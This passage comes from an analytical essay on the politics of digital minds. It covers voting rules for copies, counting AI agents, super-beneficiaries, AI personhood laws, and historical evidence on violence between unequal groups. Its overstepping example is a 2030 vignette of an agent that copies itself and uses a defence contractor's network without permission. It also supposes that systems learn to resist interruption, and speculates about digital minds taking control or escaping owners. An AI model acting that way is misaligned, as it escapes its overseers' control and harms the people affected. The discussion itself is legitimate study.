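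A government could prevent this by fixing the number of votes before copying begins. Everyone alive at that time would get one vote, and any later mind could get a vote, or part of one, only from someone who already had it. A developer would gain no votes by producing new designs. But the electorate would become hereditary, and AI systems that no voter wanted to share with would have no say. And if human children still received new votes at 18, the law would treat two equally capable newcomers differently because one was born and the other was copied or built.

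Hughes has suggested a legislature with two chambers. One might represent persons, counting every copy, while the other represented clans or biological humans, and a bill would have to pass both. With 10 billion copies and 100 million humans, each side could block the other, so the initial laws would tend to stay in force. If copies began as property, the human chamber could keep them that way. If they began free in a country that didn't tax land, they couldn't introduce a land tax without human consent. Rival clans would still compete to fill the chamber of persons.

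Limits on copying would keep the rule of one person, one vote but restrict the number of persons. Shulman and Bostrom mention reproductive permits and a bond that a parent would post to cover a new mind's needs. A bond would protect public funds but not elections, since a rich party could afford to post it. Limits on copying should be easier to enforce for voters than for workers. Hanson's businessman John Smith could hide 10,000 working copies from inspectors, but a copy who wants to vote has to register. Bostrom and Shulman would allow a state to limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to remove the reward for making them, although the copies would then lose rights because of what their makers did.

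Shulman and Bostrom defend restrictions like these by asking what humans would accept for themselves. If people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely limit how often they did it, because otherwise welfare systems would soon go bankrupt. This example supports a limit on fast reproduction for everyone much more than it supports a rule that applies only to digital minds, since a clan of digital minds that makes one copy every 20 years grows no faster than a human family.

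### Deciding how many minds there are

All of these rules need a way to count minds. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends a group of small, cheap agents to examine the router. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which system approved the connection. The eighteen identical agents could be one actor or eighteen. The other company's model could be a separate actor, or part of the same one because it worked so closely with them.

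Arbel and his co-authors distinguish two tasks for the law. "Thin" identification links each of an agent's actions to a human who can answer for it, such as the agent's owner. "Thick" identification sorts agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that courts can penalise the unit that misbehaved. They consider thick identification necessary because capable agents will make many decisions that no human reviews. A fine can deter an agent that needs money for its goals, whether or not the agent is conscious, but only if the fine reaches the right agent.

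Arbel and colleagues' solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and appear in court. Each official act would need a secure digital certificate. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other systems. Since every agent needs computing power, managers would have good reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps that trusted the wrong systems would lose their money and close. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave as single agents that respond to the law.

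A-corps would help a court decide whom to fine, but an A-corp might contain one mind or a million. The number of minds matters for welfare if, as Bostrom and Shulman think, running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. If a thousand copies shared goals and ran one A-corp, the law might reasonably treat them as one defendant and one voter but count each copy's welfare separately. Competition might also fail to make A-corps coherent, since human companies can survive for decades with managers who want different things.

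### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Digital minds could also have strong claims to money, energy and other resources. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it could get far more well-being than a human from the same resources. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that always gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Nozick used it to argue against utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being, because utilitarianism seems to require everyone to make those sacrifices.

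Digital minds might reach this position just by using little energy. If the energy that supports one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. Faster hardware would let a mind fit more subjective years into each calendar year. Designers might also change how much a mind enjoys its life. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made intense pain more common than equally intense pleasure because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance to reproduce, while no single meal can improve that chance nearly as much. An engineered mind wouldn't have to inherit this imbalance.

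Other routes depend on a particular theory of well-being. If a life goes well whenever its owner's desires are satisfied, a designer could give a digital mind a good life by making it want only that the universe contain at least fourteen stars. Some philosophers don't count desires they consider unreasonable, and could exclude this one. It is harder to dismiss a digital mind that wants friendship, knowledge and achievement, as humans do, but can have them with a fraction of the resources.

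*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom's argument mixes up individuals and groups. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, yet one of their reasons for expecting such beings is that digital minds will be numerous. The distinction matters because someone who doubts that many small claims add up to a large one could deny that a million digital minds with ordinary needs outweigh one human in great need. That person would find it harder to deny the claim of a single mind that could live a thousand subjective years on the resources a human uses in one.

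### Why other moral views face the same problem

A simple utilitarian who met super-beneficiaries would have to give them everything and let humanity die out once humans were no longer useful. Most other moral theories reject this. They don't require a person to give away all she owns, and many forbid governments from seizing one person's property just because someone else would enjoy it more.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that common political principles create serious conflicts. Many people believe that a state should give public support without discrimination, give citizens equal political power, and leave people free to reproduce. If digital minds count as people, a state that followed all three principles would soon have a digital majority that controlled taxes and property law. Its welfare budget would also run out, as it would if every new copy could claim a basic income. To avoid this,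 humans would have to favour themselves over minds with equal or greater need, or restrict copying.

Several arguments favor privileging humans over digital minds, but each has a problem. Some philosophers base fair shares on bargaining power, which would protect humans only while they were stronger. Others allow a community to put its own members first, as states do today when they spend more on poor citizens than on poorer foreigners. But an AI system that has worked beside someone for years may belong to her community more than a stranger on another continent does. A plain preference for one's own species invites comparison with racial supremacy, and Shulman and Bostrom ask readers to consider that history before relying on such a preference.

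"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes two principles of equal status. If two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, neither what they are made of nor how they came into existence should affect their moral status. They may still need different treatment because their interests may differ, and the ease of copying may justify separate rules for digital reproduction.

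A compromise could serve both groups well if digital minds made the economy vastly larger. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. If the economy grew a millionfold, 0.01 per cent of it would be a hundred times today's economy. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing by accepting this split, and they think most humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as having everything. In the *Propositions* they also list larger minimum shares for humans, up to about 10 per cent of all accessible resources, but regard the case for these as weaker.

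The *Propositions* add several protections for digital minds. AI systems that developers restrict for public safety may deserve compensation, and developers could store them and pay them later, when it was safe. The state would need the power to inspect private computers, because someone could imprison or abuse a mind inside one. To protect privacy, the inspector could be a digital mind that reports any crime and then erases everything else it saw. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* calls some of the proposals too conservative and anthropomorphic, as though they were adapted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for beings it doesn't fit. The counting problem gives this criticism some force, since a right to vote or have children depends on knowing what counts as one individual.

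Any such compromise has to last after digital minds outnumber humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans could create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to keep the agreement and design their successors to want the same. Humans could then allow every mind to vote. But many people would object that humans had chosen the voters' opinions in advance.

### Willing servants and minds that want freedom

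A willing servant is a digital mind whose life can go well or badly and who is content to serve. It accepts having an owner, doesn't object to being switched off, and doesn't ask for civil rights. A self-determining mind wants to own itself, choose its work and live under laws that protect it. A faithful upload of an ordinary person would be self-determining, because most people are. Actual digital minds might fall anywhere between the two.

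If digital minds were all willing servants without votes, humans could keep both the income from their work and control of the government. Self-determining minds would ask for wages, property and political rights, and humans might grant these voluntarily, one at a time. Voters might come to believe that the minds were conscious, or families might campaign on behalf of an AI companion or an uploaded relative. A court might decide that an existing law covered them, or businesses might want AI systems that could sign contracts. Each decision could look reasonable by itself and be hard to reverse. Eventually digital minds might own most companies and win most elections without a rebellion or any human choosing to give up control.

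Even if digital minds had exactly the same values as humans, they could be reluctant to support new generations of humans. Suppose it cost a trillion dollars to give one member of some group a good life. Many kind people would support the members already alive but hesitate to pay for another generation. Biological humans might look similarly expensive to minds that can live well on very little. How far digital minds acted on this reasoning would depend on how much they also cared about ancestors, promises and established law.

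Low wages might slow digital minds' rise, since those that earn little more than their running cost can hardly save. They couldn't easily form a union either, because employers could hire copies of someone who refused to join. Most would therefore have more political power through their votes than through their wealth, which makes the voting rules even more important. One speculative alternative is to give each group its own territory. Digital minds could then work in human countries but vote only in their own, though this would last only while the stronger group respected the border.

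People have reasons to make self-determining digital minds, even though willing servants might seem safer. Anyone who uploads herself will want her copy to care about freedom as she does. Some customers may find friendship with a digital companion hollow if it can't refuse them anything. Developers could also produce such minds by accident. A system that pursues long projects may learn to resist interruptions, and servants whose preferences can change may come to want independence after many rounds of learning and copying.

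The main moral objection to creating willing digital servants compares them with humans bred to enjoy servitude. Breeding such people and ordering them about would seem disrespectful to many, even if the people were happy. The philosophers Bales, Schwitzgebel and Garza have raised similar concerns about AI systems. Shulman and Bostrom consider a related objection to engineering a child's loyalties before birth. They reply that human parents can leave a child's character to chance, whereas a programmer has to choose a digital mind's preferences. They add that an engineered human might have suppressed desires that conflict with the engineered ones, while a digital mind could be more unified. Since the programmer has to choose, shaping an AI system's preferences isn't wrong in itself. But this doesn't show that servitude is an acceptable choice, because the programmer could choose preferences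 that leave the mind free to refuse.

Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI system can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. But they don't trust consent that a designer has built in, and they don't think consent protects workers when one unusually compliant mind can copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". Caplan expects employers to produce something close to this by selection. Bostrom and Shulman would also ask whether a mind would approve of having been created, and would avoid creating one likely to be miserable even if it did approve.

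It may also be hard to tell whether a servant is willing. Companies have an incentive to train AI systems not to claim feelings or ask for rights, so a system that never complains could be content, unconscious or trained to keep quiet. The political objection applies even to servants who are content, because a method for creating voters who reliably protect humans would work just as well for creating voters who protect a dictator.

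### What experts and the public expect

Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The sample included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other 4 claimed no particular expertise. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, which is narrower than the definition used elsewhere in this discussion. It asked only about digital minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

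| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90 per cent likely |
| Will one exist by 2030? | 20 per cent likely |
| Will one exist by 2050? | 50 per cent likely |
| Will one exist by 2100? | 65 per cent likely |
| What share of citizens will believe that digital minds exist? | 60 per cent |
| What share will favour basic protection from harm? | 50 per cent |
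| What share will favour civil rights such as self-ownership? | 30 per cent |
| Will digital minds' rights be among the five most contentious issues in US politics? | 37.5 per cent likely |

The last four questions concern a time ten years after the first digital mind, assuming that mind is an AI system produced by machine learning by 2040. The median participant expected digital minds to have as much total capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of the first one. Most also thought the public would badly underestimate that total. Most didn't expect super-beneficiaries with over a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare to contribute much to the total within the first decade.

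Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, so the sample probably overrepresents people who think such minds are likely or important. Only about 50 participants answered the questions about public attitudes, and they disagreed widely. If their median answer is right, humans would reject civil rights for digital minds by a large margin in a referendum. But human opinion would matter most when digital minds first get the vote, because those who have it would help decide whether to extend it to others.

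Public surveys so far measure beliefs about AI consciousness better than they predict how people would vote on rights for digital minds. Caviola and Saad cite a 2025 study by Dreksler, Caviola and others in which the American public and AI researchers gave the same median date, 2050, for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience. Studies by Ladak and Caviola found that ordinary people doubt that even a humanlike AI system or a full brain emulation could be conscious. These views could change once people know such a system personally, and several of the surveyed experts expected close relationships with AI to increase support for rights.

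### The law in late 2026

American law doesn't recognise any AI system as a person with its own rights and duties. Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills to keep it that way, and AI Frontiers reports that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them.

Idaho was the first US state to deny legal personhood to AI, in a 2022 law aimed mainly at campaigns for the rights of animals and nature. North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023). *Legal Personhood of Potential People* describes Utah's 2024 statute, which also denies personhood to land, plants, weather and atmospheric gases. According to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the Idaho and Utah statutes forbid courts, agencies and lawmakers to recognise AI systems as legal persons. Tennessee's legislature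 passed a bill in April 2026 that excludes AI from the state's legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

Other states have considered going further. Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 in March 2026 for a bill on AI consciousness, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would deny AI systems rights and also declare them non-sentient. Thad Claggett, who proposed Ohio's bill and chairs the House technology committee, said in News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that none of the AI bills before his committee was ready for a vote. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel has requested a bill for 2027 to stop criminals from blaming an AI system for what they did with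 it.

Supporters of these laws are variously motivated by religious belief, human responsibility for harm and child safety, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on the bills. Many bills share nearly identical wording, and almost nobody has organised against them. The summary argues that they are unlikely to achieve much, because a child can become attached to a chatbot whatever its legal status, and courts can already hold companies responsible for their products.

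The laws have little immediate effect, since AI systems had no rights to lose. They mainly stop judges from extending personhood case by case, which is one way humans might grant rights without a general decision. A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, so The Regulatory Review overstates the effect when it says that each law closes the question permanently. But someone would have to build a majority for the repeal while the minds concerned had no vote.

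*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) makes a more scientific case against AI personhood. It argues that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture, and that even if they were, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, especially given the swarm-like way advanced systems run. AI Frontiers also argues that today's language models probably shouldn't be legal persons, but it wants legislatures to leave the option open for future agents. It recommends narrower laws, such as a ban on AI voting, because a company-like status that lets a court seize an agent's money is very different from citizenship.

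None of the four enacted laws was written with uploads in mind, and their effect on an uploaded human is uncertain. The definition of AI in the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* begins with any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", which could describe an upload. A woman who uploaded herself as she was dying could lose her marriage and property if such a law applied to her. Her lawyers could reply that she was the same natural person as before, not an AI system. A second copy would have a weaker case, because the first could also claim to be that woman and might already have her name and savings.

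### Who owns an AI system that has no owner

A system that isn't a person is usually someone's property, but the owner may be hard to find. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines software that writes a newsletter, sells subscriptions and pays for its own servers. It would keep running even if the record of ownership disappeared. The economist Tyler Cowen suggests that nobody would own new agents that AI agents created without anyone's instruction. People could then profit from ownerless agents without paying tax, and those agents could undercut both human workers and taxed AI systems.

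Fagan would settle such cases with old rules of property law. Under accession, a new thing belongs to the owner of the thing it came from, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. When nobody can trace an agent's origin, the law could apply first possession, which gives an ownerless thing to whoever first takes control of it. For an agent on a large cloud service, the owner could be the first person to gain decrypted access. If catching stray agents weren't profitable, governments could offer a bounty.

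These rules work well for software that doesn't want to be free. If courts applied them to self-determining minds, accession would make every copy of an owned mind the property of that mind's owner, much as American law made the children of enslaved women the property of the slaveholder. First possession would reward people for capturing runaways. An escaped upload in Idaho or Utah would therefore have to persuade a court that she wasn't an AI system before it could consider whether she had a right to stay free.

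## What history shows about when unequal groups fight

If a court returns an upload to her owner, she may decide to fight. Free uploads might also fight to keep their wages rather than repay the humans who financed their hardware. In 1994 Hanson asked what would stop them from taking over by force.

Hanson answered that most societies contain many groups that could take over if their members coordinated, but such revolts are rare. Today's children could seize power, refuse to repay their student loans and stop paying for their parents' pensions. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight. He gave two reasons why this doesn't happen. Killing the tall would set a precedent, and next week it might be the turn of everyone with blond hair. Short people also live among tall people and have tall friends. He thought violence was more common between groups separated by geography or culture,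 such as neighbouring nations, ethnic minorities and their rulers, and slaves or other segregated classes and the people above them.

Hanson concluded that integrating uploads with biological humans would keep the peace. He wanted the two groups to live and work together, and to borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions. He advised against banishing uploads to space, the seas or "the attic", against owning them, and against taxing them especially heavily. His warning about heavy taxes limits his own proposal to tax uploads and compensate those who lose from copying.

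His example about height has a grim counterpart in Rwanda. In 1994, a few weeks after the date on his essay, Hutu extremists began a campaign that killed more than half a million Tutsi, whom propagandists had long portrayed as tall outsiders. Hutu and Tutsi spoke the same language, lived on the same hills and often married each other. Neighbours knew whom to attack, and militias at roadblocks checked identity cards that recorded each person's group. This case shows that integration can fail completely when a government organises the killing, but we would need larger samples to judge whether integration usually helps.

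### How rare violence between groups is

Fearon and Laitin (1996), in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, argued that journalists and scholars give a misleading impression by mainly studying places where ethnic groups fight. In their count for Africa between 1960 and 1979, only about 5 in 10,000 pairs of neighbouring groups had a recorded violent conflict in any given year. This supports Hanson's claim that revolt is rare, but at that rate a pair of groups still has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one conflict in a century.

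Fearon and Laitin used game theory to explain two ways groups keep the peace when individuals from different groups can cheat each other. In the first, people are afraid to start a quarrel with someone from another group because everyone expects it to spread quickly to both groups. In the second, each group disciplines its own members. If a trader cheats a customer from another group, the customer's relatives don't retaliate, because they expect the trader's own people to find and punish him.

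Fear of escalation would be a dangerous basis for peace with large copy clans, because a clan could have frequent disputes with humans even if each member rarely had one. If each member of a million-copy clan had a one in a million chance of a serious dispute with a human on any given day, the clan would average one a day. Discipline within the clan would work better. In a footnote, Hanson suggests holding all copies responsible for the crimes of any one of them, with fines where possible and insurance to spread the cost. A clan that had to pay for its members' crimes would have a reason to catch offenders itself, and its members would know better than any human detective how an offender was likely to think. But the rule would also punish innocent copies, some of whom might come to see the human courts as an enemy.

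### Inequality between groups and civil war

Digital minds and biological humans would differ in income and perhaps in political power. *Square Pegs in Round Holes* (Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch, 2014) argues that the usual measures miss the inequalities that matter for civil war. Using those measures, many researchers doubted for years that such differences caused civil wars, because countries with more inequality or more ethnic groups did not seem to have more of them. But if half of a country's people earn 1,000 dollars and half earn 9,000, its Gini coefficient is the same whether each ethnic group contains both rich and poor or one group has all the high incomes, and an ethnic leader has an obvious grievance to point to only in the second case.

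Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, measured inequality between groups directly. They estimated each group's output per person by overlaying maps of ethnic settlement on a worldwide grid of economic output in 1990. They used an expert survey to determine which groups had a share in central government, then identified groups whose members started fighting the state between 1991 and 2005. The sample covered about 450 groups a year and contained 52 outbreaks in 6,438 group-years (one group observed for one year), or about one outbreak per 124 group-years.

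Their main model excludes groups of fewer than 500,000 people, for which the estimates were unreliable. Its coefficients imply that inequality multiplies the odds of an outbreak by:

exp(1.73 × [ln(g / G)]²)

Here g is the group's output per person and G is the national average. The formula gives 1 for a group at the average, 2.3 for one twice or half as rich, and about 8 for one three times or a third as rich. Exclusion from central government separately multiplies the odds by about 3.2. Since the starting risk was around 1 per cent a year, even very unequal groups were at peace in most years.

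Both rich and poor groups fought. In Yugoslavia, the wealthy Slovenes and Croats and the poor Albanians of Kosovo were all among the groups whose wealth was far from the average. Poor groups may resent how the central government treats them, while rich ones may feel that they are subsidising everyone else. Either pattern could occur in a society with uploads. Poorly paid uploads might resent human landlords, and prosperous humans without a say in government might resent a digital majority that taxed them. Some proposals for protecting human voters would deny digital minds the vote, which would add political exclusion to economic inequality. In Cederman and colleagues' data, exclusion and inequality each appear to add to the risk of conflict, whether or not the other is present.

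The study is a weaker test of integration than it first seems. It leaves out groups who live dispersed over their whole country, because a map can't separate their output from everyone else's. These are the groups Hanson would expect to be most peaceful. The link with inequality also holds mainly for wars over territory, where people in a region want autonomy or independence. And the inequality in the data is far smaller than copying might produce. The richest group in the main sample had 3.3 times its country's average, and the poorest had a sixth. In the invented example of Ana and Bea's clan, the human has eight times the income of each copy.

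### Indian ports where peace outlasted trade

*Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha 2013) examined how two groups can live side by side, using India's medieval ports. Jha started from the puzzle that mobs have often attacked trading minorities, including the Chinese in Indonesia and South Asians in East Africa, even though trade should make peace more valuable. He used a simple model to work out when trade protects a minority.

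When locals and newcomers sell the same goods, a strong local who attacks a newcomer can take his property and may also drive out a competitor. If the newcomer sells something the locals can't provide, driving him out means losing a supplier. But this protects him only if nobody can copy what he does or take it from him. Wealth, land and machines don't protect him because an attacker can seize them, and most skills don't because the locals can learn them. Even a supplier nobody can replace may be in danger if he becomes very rich, because in a bad year robbing him may look better than years of future trade. Lasting peace therefore also requires a way to share the gains.

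Muslim traders in the Indian Ocean met these conditions from about the eighth to the seventeenth century. The pilgrimage to Mecca created a huge textile market that only Muslims could attend. Hindus couldn't steal the trading network that grew around this market, and the network was too large to copy. Any Muslim could join the trade by following the pilgrim routes, so competition among Muslim merchants kept their prices down and gave Hindu customers part of the profit. The arrangement could survive terrible violence. In 1026 an Afghan army sacked the Hindu pilgrimage centre of Somnath, but in 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple granted land to a Muslim trader in the neighbouring port.

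Jha compared how many Hindu–Muslim riots occurred between 1850 and 1950 in 59 former medieval ports and in other towns that existed in 1901. European competition had ended Muslim dominance of the sea trade long before this period.

| | Medieval ports | Natural harbours that were not medieval ports | All towns that were not medieval ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of towns | 59 | 53 | 476 |
| Average number of riots | 0.14 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
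| Share with at least one riot | 10 per cent | 17 per cent | 42 per cent |

After adjusting for geography and earlier history, Jha found about a fifth as many riots in the ports as in similar towns. The ports were also poorer and more mixed, which researchers usually associate with more violence. Traders might have chosen towns that were already peaceful, so he looked separately at towns that became ports because the medieval coastline gave them a sheltered harbour. These towns were just as peaceful, and so were ports that later silted up and lost their shipping, which suggests that continuing trade doesn't explain the result. Between 1950 and 1995, the old ports still had about half as many riots as comparable towns.

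Jha attributes this to customs and organisations that outlived the original trade. The Bohras, a Muslim trading community with a large centre in Surat, pay for clinics that non-Bohras also use and help both Hindus and Muslims after disasters and riots. Their religious leader can influence which trade a member takes up, and many Bohras sell hardware, glass and other goods that high-caste Hindus traditionally avoided. Elsewhere, merchants formed associations and joint ventures that included both Hindus and Muslims. These local arrangements seem to matter most when politicians have little reason to protect a minority.

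Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles from Surat and with a similar share of Muslims, had no such advantage. Hindu and Muslim weavers there competed for court patronage. Each caste and religious group lived in one of 356 walled enclosures and barred the gates at night. In the Gujarat riots of 2002, Ahmadabad had 24 days of rioting and more than 324 deaths, while a newspaper later called Surat an "oasis of peace". Across India, former mint towns, where the two groups probably also competed for patronage, had nearly twice as many riots as other towns. Proximity alone did little to protect people, who were safer where each group had something the other needed.

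Humans and digital minds would have a lot to trade, but little of it meets Jha's conditions. Digital workers would supply skills, which a thief could take by copying a trained mind. Humans would mostly supply land, electricity and capital, which someone stronger could seize. Services that only humans can provide are harder to seize, but they protect humans from digital minds only if digital minds want them. A human patient's preference for a human therapist gives an AI system no reason to keep therapists alive. Uploads would be better customers, since many would still want to see their families or watch humans play live football.

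### When the majority learns the minority's trade

In the Protestant parts of Germany, the Reformation removed an economic advantage that Jews had held over Christians. The Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend at interest but tolerated lending by Jews, who were also better educated on average. Moneylending became the main occupation of German Jews. After 1517, Protestant regions relaxed the ban and encouraged schooling, so Christians there began to compete with Jewish lenders, while Catholic regions kept the ban.

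In *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, Becker and Pascali (2019) asked whether attacks on Jews followed this change. They collected records of killings and expulsions in German cities for each century from 1300 to 1900, and searched the titles of books printed between 1450 and 1600 for hostility to Jews. After the Reformation, both persecution and hostile books became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones.

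The increase was largest in trading cities and in cities where Jews had been moneylenders before the Reformation. Becker and Pascali take this as evidence that competition in lending was responsible, and not just religion, since Martin Luther's vicious pamphlet called for Jews to be driven out whatever their work. But they can't rule out that Luther's readers were angriest where they knew a Jewish lender. The effects lasted into the 1890s, when anti-Semitic parties in Prussia won a larger share of the vote in Protestant counties.

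A group's economic usefulness can also put it in danger. In *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* (2020), Irena Grosfeld, Seyhun Orcan Sakalli and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied pogroms, or mob attacks on Jews, in eastern Europe between 1800 and 1927. Pogroms broke out when crop failures coincided with political turmoil, mainly where Jews dominated moneylending and the grain trade. Crop failures alone did not lead to pogroms. In ordinary bad years, a lender could give a farmer more time to pay, and both expected to do business again. When the political order was collapsing, neither could count on that, and a farmer who couldn't repay had less to lose by attacking his creditor.

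The two histories put humans in different positions. If humans lend to uploads who work for wages, the Russian evidence suggests that the greatest danger to humans would be a crash in upload wages during a constitutional crisis. A rule that automatically postponed loan payments in such a crash would be a cheap way to protect them. If humans have instead lost their jobs to digital minds, they resemble the Jewish lenders whose trade Protestants learned. But those lenders were hated because they still competed with Protestants. Humans who could no longer compete for any job would attract less of that hostility, though digital minds might still want the land and power stations that humans owned.

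The Indian ports stayed calm after Muslims lost their advantage partly because European companies took over much of the shipping, so the Hindus of Surat did not become the Muslims' main rivals. Both groups had also had centuries to build shared organisations and find new trades that complemented each other. Hatred can last as long as tolerance. Becker and Pascali cite research by Nico Voigtländer and Joachim Voth showing that German cities with pogroms in 1348 were also more anti-Semitic between the world wars. Early relations between digital minds and humans could likewise matter long after the economic reasons for them have gone.

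### Why most slave revolts failed

Hanson lists slavery among his violent separations, and here he is right that many slaves rebelled. But most revolts failed, so a slave society could be violent without being unstable.

*The Costs of Coercion* (2001), by Stephen Behrendt, David Eltis and David Richardson, estimates that captives on slave ships rose against the crew on about one voyage in ten. An average revolt killed about 25 people. The captives usually outnumbered the sailors many times over, but they were chained below deck for much of the voyage, often didn't share a language, and faced a crew with guns. Even a group that took the ship might not know how to sail it. On the Spanish schooner *Amistad* in 1839, captives killed the captain and ordered two surviving slaveholders to steer for Africa. The two men sailed east by day but turned back north-west at night, until an American naval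 vessel seized the ship off Long Island. The US Supreme Court freed the Africans in 1841.

Slave-ship revolts made voyages more expensive even when they failed, because shipowners had to pay for extra sailors, weapons and barriers. Behrendt, Eltis and Richardson estimated that the cost of resistance kept about a million Africans from being shipped to the Americas over the history of the trade.

The main exception was Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, France's richest colony. In 1791 it had about 500,000 enslaved people, 30,000 white colonists and a similar number of free people of colour. The French Revolution had already set white colonists against free people of colour, and royalists against republicans, when enslaved people in the north revolted that August. Drivers and coachmen, whom owners trusted to move between plantations, helped organise the revolt, and many of the rebels had been soldiers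 in African wars. Spain, at war with France from 1793, armed some of the rebel leaders. French officials then abolished slavery in the colony, partly to win the rebels over, and France extended abolition to all its colonies in 1794.

When Napoleon sent an army in 1802 and restored slavery in other colonies, the former slaves fought again. Yellow fever killed much of the French force, and Haiti declared independence in January 1804. Its first ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, then ordered the killing of most of the remaining French colonists, several thousand people, many of whom had taken no part in the fighting.

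The Haitian rebels had a divided enemy, experienced fighters, foreign weapons and a disease that killed newly arrived Europeans faster than it killed the rebels. Numbers alone don't explain their victory, since slaves were a large majority in Jamaica too. In December 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans joined a strike and uprising, but a united colonial government put it down within weeks and hanged over 300 people. The shock strengthened the abolition campaign in Britain, and Parliament voted to end slavery in 1833.

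Enslaved digital minds would start with some of these advantages. Copies share a language and remember the same friends, and they can send a message across the world in a fraction of a second. But an owner who controls the hardware can pause a worker instantly, which no overseer could do. Even after escaping, the minds would need computers and electricity to keep running, much as the *Amistad* captives needed a crew. Their chances would depend on whether some of them already ran power stations and data centres, or whether a rival company or government would give them hardware. Owners who feared a revolt could keep them off the network, but they would lose work and have to pay for guarding them, as slavers had to pay for extra sailors.

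### Living together or apart

Slavery also shows why mixing is a poor definition of integration. Enslaved cooks and nurses spent all day with their owners' families, and some grew up beside the children who would inherit them. Yet enslaved people had no right to leave, own property or testify against those families in court. Hanson's version of integration gives uploads these rights. The evidence from civil wars and Indian ports supports equal standing and mutual gain more strongly than it supports physical closeness.

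Some writers would rather keep very different minds apart. Russell Wallace's proposal for "domain protection" would divide space and resources into domains, each with its own rules. One might forbid copying and keep human life much as it is, while another might let digital minds copy and change themselves freely. An authority above the domains, perhaps an AI system, would guard the borders. People in the human domain would not have to outbid uploads for land or win elections against them. Unlike Hanson's plan, Wallace's doesn't depend on the two groups liking each other or on humans staying useful.

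Drawing the borders can itself cause violence. When Britain divided India in 1947, at least 12 million people fled across the new borders, and estimates of the death toll range from 200,000 to 2 million. Jha thinks the expulsions partly explain why the old ports' advantage shrank afterwards. Separating digital minds from humans could be gentler, because an upload can move by sending her state to a computer elsewhere. She would still lose her neighbours, and a spouse in a biological body couldn't follow her.

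A border then has to hold against people who gain from crossing it. In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux by treaty. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. The Sioux had no power to enforce the treaty, and the settlers needed little from them except the land. A human domain with sunlight and minerals could become equally tempting once its neighbours had used up their own. Wallace's guardian would be its only protection, so human safety would depend on who built the guardian and whether anyone could later change it.

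Separation also removes the people who might object to a war. Digital minds who work with humans, lend to them or visit human relatives have something to lose from one, while those who have never met a human know only what others tell them about humans. But if relations break down, humans scattered among digital neighbours would be easy to find, as the Tutsi were. The best arrangement might be a shared economy with territory to which humans could retreat, but no study cited here has tested that combination, and groups that hold territory can also fight to make it independent.

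### What speed and copying change

All of these cases involved humans who lived at the same speed and needed about twenty years to raise the next generation. The customs of the Indian ports developed over hundreds of years. A society of minds running a thousand times faster than humans would live through two centuries in 73 days. Digital minds could develop elaborate customs for getting along with each other in that time, but humans would barely have begun to learn them.

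Friendship would suffer too, because if a human took a minute to answer a question, a friend running a thousand times faster would experience that minute as almost 17 hours. Uploads who wanted to stay close to humans would have to run near human speed. They could act as go-betweens, much as the Bohras traded between groups, but faster minds might make most of the decisions without them. In his debate with Hanson, Hughes said he would want strong regulation to slow the whole transition if the economy began doubling every few weeks, and called a rapid change "both dangerous and anti-democratic". Hanson also expects sudden change to cause military and social instability, but he thinks delay would only make the change more sudden.

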